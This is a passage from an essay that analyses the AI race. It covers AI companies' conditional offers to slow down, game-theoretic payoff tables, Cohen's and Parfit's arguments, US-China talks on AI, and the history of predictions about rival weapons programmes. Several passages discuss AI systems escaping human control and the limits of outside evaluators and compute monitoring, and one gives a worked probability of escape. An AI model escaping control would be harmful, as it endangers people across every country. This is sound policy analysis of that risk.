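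A racer can still bluff, but in the opposite direction from the manager in Cohen's bluff case. The manager pretends that she would behave worse than she really would, by working less after a tax rise, and a tax rise will expose her. The racer pretends that it would behave better than it really would, by slowing down after its rivals do. Only a slowdown by its rivals will expose the bluff, and that may never come, so a company can offer to slow down for years without having to do it.

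A company that sincerely offers to slow down if its rivals do has answered only part of the citizen's question. In an invented example, three companies are racing and the public faces a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, which would fall to 11 percent if one company slowed down and to 5 percent if all three did. The company is offering its share of a seven-point reduction, which is very valuable, but it could achieve one of those points now by slowing down alone. If it doesn't, it needs a further reason, such as what it would lose by slowing down, or evidence that a less careful rival would take the lead and raise the overall risk.

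### The offers of September and November

Amodei's September essay is a detailed example of conditional restraint. It sets out three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own, giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

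The step Anthropic took alone does not slow the race, though it makes a promise to slow down easier to check. The other two steps would slow it, but both depend on other people. Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. This means Anthropic gives up less by making the offer, but it may also make the offer harder for others to accept if those who are behind have to agree to stay there.

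He once saw little point in slowing down. He wrote that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the systems were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic has so far delayed itself by six weeks.

The November essay did include restraint that doesn't depend on anyone else acting first. Besides the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier, according to Parekh. He also noted that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

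In the same essay, Amodei said he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so if Anthropic keeps it, the company would stop even if authoritarian states carried on. For Amodei, then, rivals may give Anthropic a reason to hurry, but not a reason to build something that nobody can make safe.

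A citizen should welcome this promise but not rely on it. Safe AI can be possible and still unlikely at the present pace. Amodei once put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. At those odds a good outcome is probable, so the promise would not apply. Anthropic is also the only judge of whether its belief has changed.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that companies would agree on these limits and could raise them over time, but would have to put safeguards in place before each increase. One reason for a limit is that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding,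 even if its designers had given it exactly the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted Altman and Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Like Amodei, they combine a limit that seems to hold whatever rivals do with a plan that works only if rivals join. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A citizen could ask what OpenAI would do if a Chinese company went past the agreed limit. If OpenAI would follow, its "never" applies only as long as nobody else goes first.

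Companies have already written that kind of exception into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, it would add little risk itself. In that case, it promised to admit how large the overall risk was and to press the American government to act.

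These clauses specify when conditional restraint ends. How well a company could defend them to a citizen depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second unguarded model may add little danger. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, each reckless developer adds another chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75 percent, nearly double the risk from one system.

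### What would show that an offer is sincere?

Karpf doubted that Amodei would stand by his offer if it conflicted with Anthropic's interests. He accepted that Amodei believes what he writes, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thought all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

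Amodei had expected some of this. He wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. By November he could also point to a delayed model and a paused release, which are hard to explain as ways of getting ahead. But Anthropic went public that month, and steps it calls experiments are easy to revise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took a middle position. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that by racing towards superintelligence it leads others to race as well.

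One way for a company to make its offer more believable is to name its conditions. If Anthropic offered to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google agreed to do the same, that would be much easier to hold it to than Amodei's statement that the company may lengthen its wait over time. Precise offers can also start small. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that major arms-control agreements have relied on ceilings, timetables, verification and gradual reductions. A company that fears stopping alone for a year may be able to risk waiting alone for two weeks, and can then see who follows.

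A racer can also let outsiders check on it. Karpf objected that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either depend on its money or earn so much less than its staff that they would soon apply for jobs there. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron, and argued that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the law requires the banks to admit them. Some evidence now counts against the most pessimistic version of this objection. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is not reassuring to the public. However, outside evaluators still have no power to stop a training run, even when they are free to publish bad news.

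The most convincing evidence would be a company that slowed down because a rival had done so. OpenAI delayed some training in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but neither company presented its delay as a response to the other's. OpenAI was reacting to its own security failure, and Amodei said that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

### Employees and governments

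An employee who asks why her company is racing is part of the "we" that has to answer. She also chose the job and gets paid for it, so the company can justify the risk to her more easily than to a stranger. But she can't accept the risk on her neighbours' behalf, and they can ask her the same question. She has more influence over the company than they do, even if she stays. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that companies care a good deal about why talented people choose one employer over another. Anthropic is also moving staff to safety work, including some of the senior people who led its work on capabilities.

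When a company says that it would slow down if its rivals did, a citizen can only hope that they will, but a government can require all the companies in its territory to slow down together. None of them can then say that it would be stopping alone. A company that has said it would slow down on this condition can't consistently oppose a law that meets that condition.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for laws. Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements and will support state legislation until Congress acts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow AI development. In a reply to Amodei's September plan, Karpf wrote that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to do the testing that Anthropic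 already does.

That criticism fits the November plan less well. Amodei now proposes that governments or licensed testers should be able to block training as well as releases, which could stop Anthropic's own models. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety law. Liability lets citizens seek compensation, not just an explanation, though no company could compensate the victims of a worldwide catastrophe.

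An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so a company can still tell Congress that strict rules would help China. The company really is predicting what other people will do, as British ministers did when they predicted what the bankers of Zurich would do. But Congress can ask how strict the rules could be before America lost its lead. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

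American voters can put these questions to their representatives, but people in other countries face the same dangers and have no vote on American laws. An article from the Toda Peace Institute argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, a coalition of democracies can't be the only body that governs them. It proposed giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A company that justifies racing to Americans as a way to keep America ahead would have to explain to Brazilians, for example, what that lead would do for Brazil.

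## Can rivals make the same argument to each other?

Unlike a citizen who asks a company why it is racing, a rival is also in the race. When one racer tells another, "You will race whatever I do, so I must race too," the other can say the same thing back. Cohen described a confrontation with this kind of symmetry, though it was about soldiers and independence.

### Moscow's generals and Lithuania's leaders

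Lithuania declared its independence from the Soviet Union in March 1990, and the following January Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in its capital, Vilnius. In his lectures that May, Cohen imagined Moscow's generals making this argument to the leaders of the independence movement:

1. We should avoid widespread bloodshed.
2. If you go on seeking independence, we will use force, and there will be widespread bloodshed.
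3. Therefore you should stop seeking independence.

The Lithuanians could ask the generals why they would use force. If the generals brushed the question aside, they would be refusing to belong to a justificatory community with the Lithuanians, whose members accept that they may have to justify conduct on which a policy depends. But the Lithuanians had an argument of the same form:

1. We should avoid widespread bloodshed.
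2. If you use force, we will go on seeking independence anyway, and there will be widespread bloodshed.
3. Therefore you should drop your plan to use force.

If both sides mean what they say, both minor premises are true. There will be bloodshed unless one side gives way, and neither argument shows which side should. Cohen thought the Lithuanians might also feel no duty to explain themselves. If both sides felt such a duty, each would try to show that the other's minor premise *ought* to be false, whether or not it was true. The generals might appeal to Soviet law, for example, and the Lithuanians to a nation's right to govern itself. One of these answers can be far better than the other, but neither side can win the exchange by being determined, because the other side is determined too.

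A racer could adapt the generals' argument and tell a rival, "A race would be dangerous, and if you build advanced AI, we will too, so you shouldn't." If each side said this and also promised to hold back in return, they would have the beginnings of an agreement. Someone making the race argument instead treats the rival's racing as settled and uses it to justify racing too, without asking the rival for anything.

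### "You will race, so I must"

Suppose two companies or countries, Alpha and Beta, are racing. Alpha says it must race because Beta will race whatever Alpha does. Beta asks for evidence, and Alpha points to Beta's new data centres. Alpha then asks Beta why it is building them, and Beta replies that Alpha will race whatever Beta does.

These two statements are in tension. If Beta is racing only because Alpha is, it isn't true that Beta will race regardless of what Alpha does, and the same goes for Alpha. Both predictions can be true only if something keeps each side from learning or believing that the other has stopped. For instance, if Alpha announced a halt, Beta might suspect a secret laboratory and carry on.

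Suppose Alpha and Beta do distrust each other this much, so that both predictions are true. Alpha then has a comprehensive justification for racing only if Beta is also justified in racing. But if Beta's only ground is that Alpha will race, Beta is justified only if Alpha is, which makes the reasoning circular. Either both are justified or neither is, and nothing they have said gives us a reason to believe one over the other. The pair therefore has no comprehensive justification, though each may still have an ordinary one, as the parents did for paying the ransom.

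The same thing happens on a small scale in a noisy restaurant. The people at one table shout because the people at the next table are shouting, and the people there give the same explanation. Both explanations are true, and either group would be foolish to whisper while the other shouts, but neither explanation is a reason for both groups to shout.

To avoid circular reasoning, a racer needs a reason to race other than that its rival is racing. One possible reason is that neither side can check what the other is doing. Both sides could accept this, since it is equally true of both, but it supports racing only while checking is impossible. Anyone who relies on it should therefore also be trying to make checking possible. A country that turns away inspectors while complaining of its rival's secrecy is helping to keep checking impossible.

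Compliance with an agreement may be easier to check than racers suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, noted that the most advanced systems may continue to require large computer clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. They accepted that more efficient methods could make monitoring harder, and that inspections might reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

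### When the prediction matters

The race argument depends on a prediction about rivals, but sometimes that prediction should make no difference to what a racer does, depending on what each side stands to gain or lose. The table gives invented payoffs for two situations that game theorists often use. Higher figures are better for us, and the rival's payoffs mirror ours.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
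|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| We race and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| We hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gets us 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better for us in both cases, so we don't need to predict what the rival will do. If a company with these payoffs says it is racing *because* others will, it is not giving its real reason, since it would also race if they held back. For the same reason, nobody should believe its offer to slow down if the others do, unless someone can enforce it.

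This assumes that our choice doesn't influence the rival's. With these figures, holding back would be better if it raised the rival's chance of holding back by more than 33 percentage points.

In the assurance game, a racer's better choice depends on its prediction of what the rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one-half. At 70 percent, for example, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, while at 30 percent holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6. A racer with these payoffs can sincerely offer to hold back if its rival does, because it prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. Two such racers may still race for years if each thinks the other will probably race, and each one's racing will seem to confirm the other's prediction.

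With some payoffs, the prediction that others will build the technology anyway is also a reason not to race. Suppose that a contest between two hurried developers is so dangerous that we would rather let the rival win. In the prisoner's dilemma column, this changes the payoff when both race from 1 to −1. The game is now chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If the rival is certain to race, we get −1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A company that believed this could truthfully make the prediction, and should conclude that it ought to stay out. It should also doubt rivals who claim that nothing can stop them, because in chicken each driver gains by seeming unable to swerve.

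A speaker who says "They will race, so we must" is assuming something like the assurance game. Someone who thinks the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma should admit that the rival's plans don't affect whether to race. Someone who fears a two-sided race more than defeat should conclude that if the rival will race, we shouldn't.

### A principle that defeats itself

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gave a general account of what goes wrong in a prisoner's dilemma. He called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. "Directly" means that the trouble comes from people succeeding in doing what the theory requires, not from trying and failing. "Do whatever is best for your own country" is such a principle when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's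 dilemma. If both countries follow it, both race and each gets 1, instead of the 3 each would have got if neither had followed it.

Parfit did not think this refutes the theory that it is rational to pursue our own interests. Each country still does better for itself by racing, whatever the other does, and a theory about what is rational for one agent doesn't have to work as a code for a group. He thought it was a much more serious problem for a moral principle, because morality is supposed to guide how all of us act.

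Parfit's examples included parents who have a special duty to their own children. Each parent can either benefit his own child or give the other's child a greater benefit. If both put their own children first, both children end up worse off, although each parent has done what he thought was his duty. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising in such cases, so that parents would ideally do what is better for all the children, at least when enough of them will do it.

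Politicians who defend racing usually argue as these parents do. When Johnson said that a moratorium would endanger the security of every American family, he was appealing to a government's duty to its own citizens. A Chinese official could appeal to the same duty to Chinese families. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would be doing their duty as they see it, and both sets of families would be less safe than if neither had raced.

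A conditional principle such as "Race only if your rival will race" is not self-defeating, because two countries can both follow it by holding back. It is incomplete, though, since they can also both follow it by racing. It needs a way for them to reach restraint together, such as an agreement or a small first step by one of them.

### Is there a race to win?

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and developers' behaviour doesn't reveal them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compared developers to chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Likewise, the fact that many people are trying to build AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is in their interest.

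Grace thought the distinction important because two common excuses for racing depend on it. Racers say that winning matters enough to justify great harm to other people, and that seeking an agreement is pointless because their rivals have so much to gain from racing. Both excuses require that the incentives reward speed, not just that rivals are going fast.

Her own analogy was several cities, each hurrying to drag a giant wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She asked whether seeing other cities pull in their horses is reason enough to want the biggest one in our own square.

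This is a good reply to someone who infers the payoffs from other people's behaviour, but the image is a little too comforting. Soldiers inside a neighbour's horse would mainly threaten the neighbour, while an AI system that escaped control in one country could endanger every country. That gives us a strong reason to warn the neighbour, but hardly a reason to bring in a horse too. Grace's point also leaves open what to do about a mistaken rival. China's leaders may still race if they wrongly believe that they must win. Correcting that belief should at least be easier than changing the payoffs.

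Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tried to work out the payoffs, and argued that no country should race even if it cares only about itself. They started by granting much of what supporters of racing believe. Supporters think that developers may soon build AI that matches the best humans at all mental work, and that the first country to control it could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave each side a payoff of 2 if both race.

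They then changed the figures in three steps. First, they lowered the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI systems might escape control, a malicious group might misuse systems that work perfectly, or a country that feared defeat might start a war. Better technical methods for controlling AI would mainly reduce the risk of escape. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time. Racing would slow the technical work too, because if each generation of systems is replaced in half the time, researchers have half as long to study it.

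The result is the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, so racing still has the higher payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second change lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country might need a very large lead to dominate the others. Its rivals could also catch up by stealing its models or hold it back by sabotaging its data centres. They wrote that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, but racing still has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races.

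Their case therefore rests on the third change, which raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Countries that are not racing could cooperate on safety research, misuse prevention and inspection methods, and they would have less reason to fear a war. With these payoffs, the two countries are in an assurance game, in which holding back is better if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum asked readers to attend to the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate.

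This last change is also the hardest to defend, because countries benefit from cooperation only if they manage to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but they did not try to assess how likely cooperation is with AI. They also suggested severe economic sanctions against countries that break an agreement. A sanction can by itself change a country's best choice. If racing while a rival holds back is worth 4 and the sanction reduces that to 2, the country does better to hold back too, which is worth 3.

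They could have made more of their second point. If the winner can't dominate the loser, losing is not so terrible, yet they left the payoff for holding back alone at 0. Anyone who thinks that payoff should be higher than the payoff when both race would have reason to hold back even against a rival certain to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They thought nobody is in that situation, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race. Many racers say they are in that situation, so a supporter of the race argument could accept most of the paper and dispute only this point.

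### Can both sides be the better one?

Parfit noticed that a theory can't be directly collectively self-defeating if it gives everyone the same aims. The heads of AI companies often say they want AI to go well for everybody. If they all had this aim and agreed about the facts, they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can get into one by disagreeing about which of them is safer.

Imagine that two companies care only about avoiding a catastrophe. They agree that the risk is 10 percent if both hold back and 20 percent if both race. But each believes that the risk would be 8 percent if it raced alone and 25 percent if its rival raced alone. Each company then expects to reduce the risk by racing, from 10 to 8 percent if the rival holds back and from 25 to 20 percent if the rival races. So they both race, and the risk is 20 percent instead of 10, even though neither has a selfish motive.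 At least one of them is wrong about who is safer.

The better-us claim might still be true of one side. Alpha may be more careful than Beta, just as the Lithuanians may have had a much better case than the generals. An outsider would be wrong to dismiss both claims just because they sound alike. But Alpha has to say what makes it better, with reasons that can count for someone who isn't already on its side.

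The rival doesn't have to agree. The parents' complaint against a kidnapper holds even if he is unmoved by it. Criticism of the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance can likewise still be sound if the Party rejects it. To judge whether it is sound, an American could imagine putting it to a Chinese citizen who lives under that surveillance and would also live with the results of an American victory.

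If Alpha sincerely makes the better-us claim, that it should race because it is safer, it should be willing to give way if Beta becomes safer. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A country that would race just as hard against a more careful rival must have some other reason for racing.

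The speaker may also be better than the rival on one risk but not on another. A democratic government may be much less likely than an authoritarian one to use AI to oppress people. That difference is important, but it doesn't show that the democratic government's AI systems are less likely to escape control. If it rushes them, citizens of either country could lose everything in an accident.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, urged the United States to compete fiercely. He feared that whoever controlled superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He thought the country could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety when the most dangerous stage arrived, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues replied that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. They added that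 China might start a war before the United States gained one, and that the Trump administration had shown little interest in whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

This criticism is strongest against a claim about what a country will do with its lead many years from now, because the people who control the lead by then may not be the ones who promised to use it well. Aschenbrenner could answer that China's government has the same problem and fewer courts and elections to restrain it. That is a fair reply if the choice is between an American monopoly and a Chinese one.

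People in a third country would probably not accept that the only choices are an American victory and a Chinese one. A Kenyan might prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but still prefer that both countries slow down and admit inspectors. To persuade her that the United States should race, an American would have to show that the two countries can't reach an agreement or that an agreement would be worse for her. He could also offer her something that doesn't depend on trusting the winner, such as outside inspection of American laboratories or a share in decisions about how to use the technology.

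Finally, suppose Alpha's reasons convince Beta to step aside. Alpha then has no one to race. The better-us claim can therefore justify racing only against a rival who remains unpersuaded, and Alpha should at least have tried to persuade that rival.

### How a slowdown looks from China

Chinese commentators' responses to the American proposals of September 2026 show how far apart the two sides' reasons are. When Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, other Americans replied that there could be no moratorium. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted several Chinese experts who thought that both camps shared the goal of containing China and keeping America ahead.

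One of them, the telecommunications expert Ma Jihua, said that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that none of them would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei makes the same kind of prediction about authoritarian states, and Ma's readers could likewise use his as a reason for China not to slow down. Ma was too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training, although neither has left the race.

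Another of Qi's experts, the trade researcher Zhou Mi, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat other countries. If he is right, Americans who predict that China will race are partly basing that prediction on what they would do themselves. But Zhou offered no evidence, and Ma's prediction about American companies could be a projection too.

The charge of containment has more support. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that in the essay where he asked for a slower pace, Amodei also wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against distillation. The Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong told the newspaper that American executives were trying to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, and so move "from racers to rule-setters". The newspaper also noted that Amodei published the essay a day after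 news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

Amodei can answer that he believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and that without export controls China would have no reason to agree to anything. Both may be true, but he could hardly expect a Chinese official to accept these reasons, because they amount to saying that China should slow down and also stay behind.

An invented example shows why the form of a slowdown matters. Suppose the leader's systems are at level 10 on some scale of ability, the follower's are at level 8, and both improve by four levels a year. The follower will reach the leader's present level in six months. If both agree to halve their speed, the gap stays at two levels, but the follower now needs a year to reach level 10. A speed limit therefore makes the leader's advantage last longer. If they instead agree to stop at level 12, the leader gets there in six months and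 has to wait, and the follower catches up six months later.

Both agreements would reduce the danger, but a leader will naturally favour a speed limit, while a follower will favour a ceiling. Each can find a respectable safety argument for the agreement that suits it. One way to test such an argument is to ask whether the speaker would still make it after changing places with the rival. The two sides could compromise on a speed limit now and a ceiling later, or on a ceiling that rises only when both have shown they can control what they have already built.

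The Chinese responses also have a gap, since none of the experts Qi interviewed proposed that Chinese companies slow down in return for an American slowdown. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whom both articles quoted, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and he asked all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. In these remarks he objected to how Americans talk about the race but didn't say how fast China itself intends to go.

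Chinese officials do say that the two countries should cooperate. In May, after Trump visited China, Guo said that as leading AI powers they needed to work together to improve AI governance, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In June, a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, opposed an "AI Iron Curtain" and argued that competition and cooperation should coexist, according to the South China Morning Post.

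American leaders such as Trump and Johnson have been more willing than Chinese leaders to use the race argument openly. But China's public language may not reflect its plans, since a country that is behind has good reason to praise openness and warn against confrontation while it catches up.

### Do rival states owe each other an answer?

American AI companies could hardly deny that they owe one another a justification. They operate under the same laws and hire each other's staff, and their leaders argue with one another in public. According to the Global Times, Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's September essay, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

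States are a harder case. In a footnote, Cohen quoted Rawls, who thought that the difference principle depends on a sense of closeness among citizens that we can't expect among states. If Rawls was right, Americans may not owe the Chinese an explanation for being richer. But people who endanger others owe them an explanation even without that closeness. A man who stores explosives beside his neighbour's house owes the neighbour a reason even if they have never spoken and dislike each other. If racing endangers everyone, as many racers say, then each government owes the other country's people at least a reason for racing.

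A government might reply that it will explain itself as soon as its rival does. This would be circular again, with each side staying silent because the other is. Either side can easily break the circle, because it can explain its policy without giving it up.

The two governments have started to talk, though mostly about other things. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements that followed. Both governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up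 a channel for incidents. The two texts nearly match, except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue".

An incident channel is useful, but it doesn't show that either side feels answerable to the other. We might want a telephone line even to Cohen's Martians, to warn them that a strange signal was an accident. A dialogue about risks is better evidence, because each side may have to explain why it is taking those risks. The evidence is stronger if officials ask each other about the speed of their own programmes, rather than only about dangers from criminals and accidents.

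Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and they differed in much the same way. Trump opposed global rules that he thought might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position fits what a follower would want, since common rules would bind the leader too. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that the United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

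The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Each country can propose this rule to the other without embarrassment, because it applies equally to both and neither has to believe that it is the better one. An American general who kept a human in charge could ask a Chinese general to do the same, and a Chinese general who did so could ask the American with equally good reason.

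Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether a human had made a decision or had only pressed a button when a machine recommended it. Each side has a selfish reason to keep the promise, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. The promise is therefore easier to believe than one to give up an advantage, but it is weaker evidence that either government thinks it owes the other an answer.

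Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. So the two governments have accepted a common rule about what their armed forces may let AI do, but not about how quickly their companies may build it.

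## How accurate were earlier predictions that a rival would build a weapon?

Nobody can yet check whether China would build superintelligence regardless of what the United States did. But governments have made similar predictions about rivals' weapons, and historians can now compare some of them with what the rival was doing. The best-documented examples are the German atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

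### The German atomic bomb

The United States and Britain began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reasons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in England, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons, and they knew that German scientists might have done the same.

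Germany never built an atomic bomb and essentially decided not to, the historian David Holloway said in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the physicists weren't serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, didn't want Hitler to have the weapon, or never tried very hard to find out what it would take. Holloway had seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. The American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

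The Allies did not know this for most of the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how much progress the Germans had made. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that one of Heisenberg's colleagues had left in Strasbourg, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. In his memoir, Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

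One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave the project. A Pole who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, he had feared since 1939 that somebody would build the bomb, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", as The Independent quoted him. He joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. He already doubted that the Germans could be ahead, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, but he stayed because they might still find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to go home, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

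*Rotblat Account* describes why other scientists stayed, even those who had joined mainly because of Germany. Most often they told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral qualms. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) notes that almost no scientist challenged building the bomb before Germany's defeat.

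Rotblat began working on the atomic bomb because he thought Germany might build one, and he left when he learned that it wasn't. Most of his colleagues had started for the same reason but didn't treat the absence of a German bomb as a reason to stop. They may have had other good reasons to continue, but they could no longer justify their work by saying that Hitler would build the bomb anyway. Rotblat might have asked them about this, but security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

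The Allies' bomb also sped up the Soviet project, which had received little effort until then. In early 1945 it was about as small as the German project, and that May its leaders asked for only about 400 more people for its main laboratory. Stalin made it a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them uranium miners. Holloway thought that Soviet physicists could have made a bomb without stolen American secrets, though more slowly.

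The original prediction was wrong but reasonable, because on the evidence available in 1941 it would have been reckless to bet that Hitler would not get a bomb. Nobody tried restraint, and it is hard to imagine an agreement with him that anyone could have trusted. But the case for hurrying depended on what Germany was doing, and Germany had scaled back its bomb effort more than two years before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg.

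### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This weapon would use an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and in theory it could be as powerful as its makers liked. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

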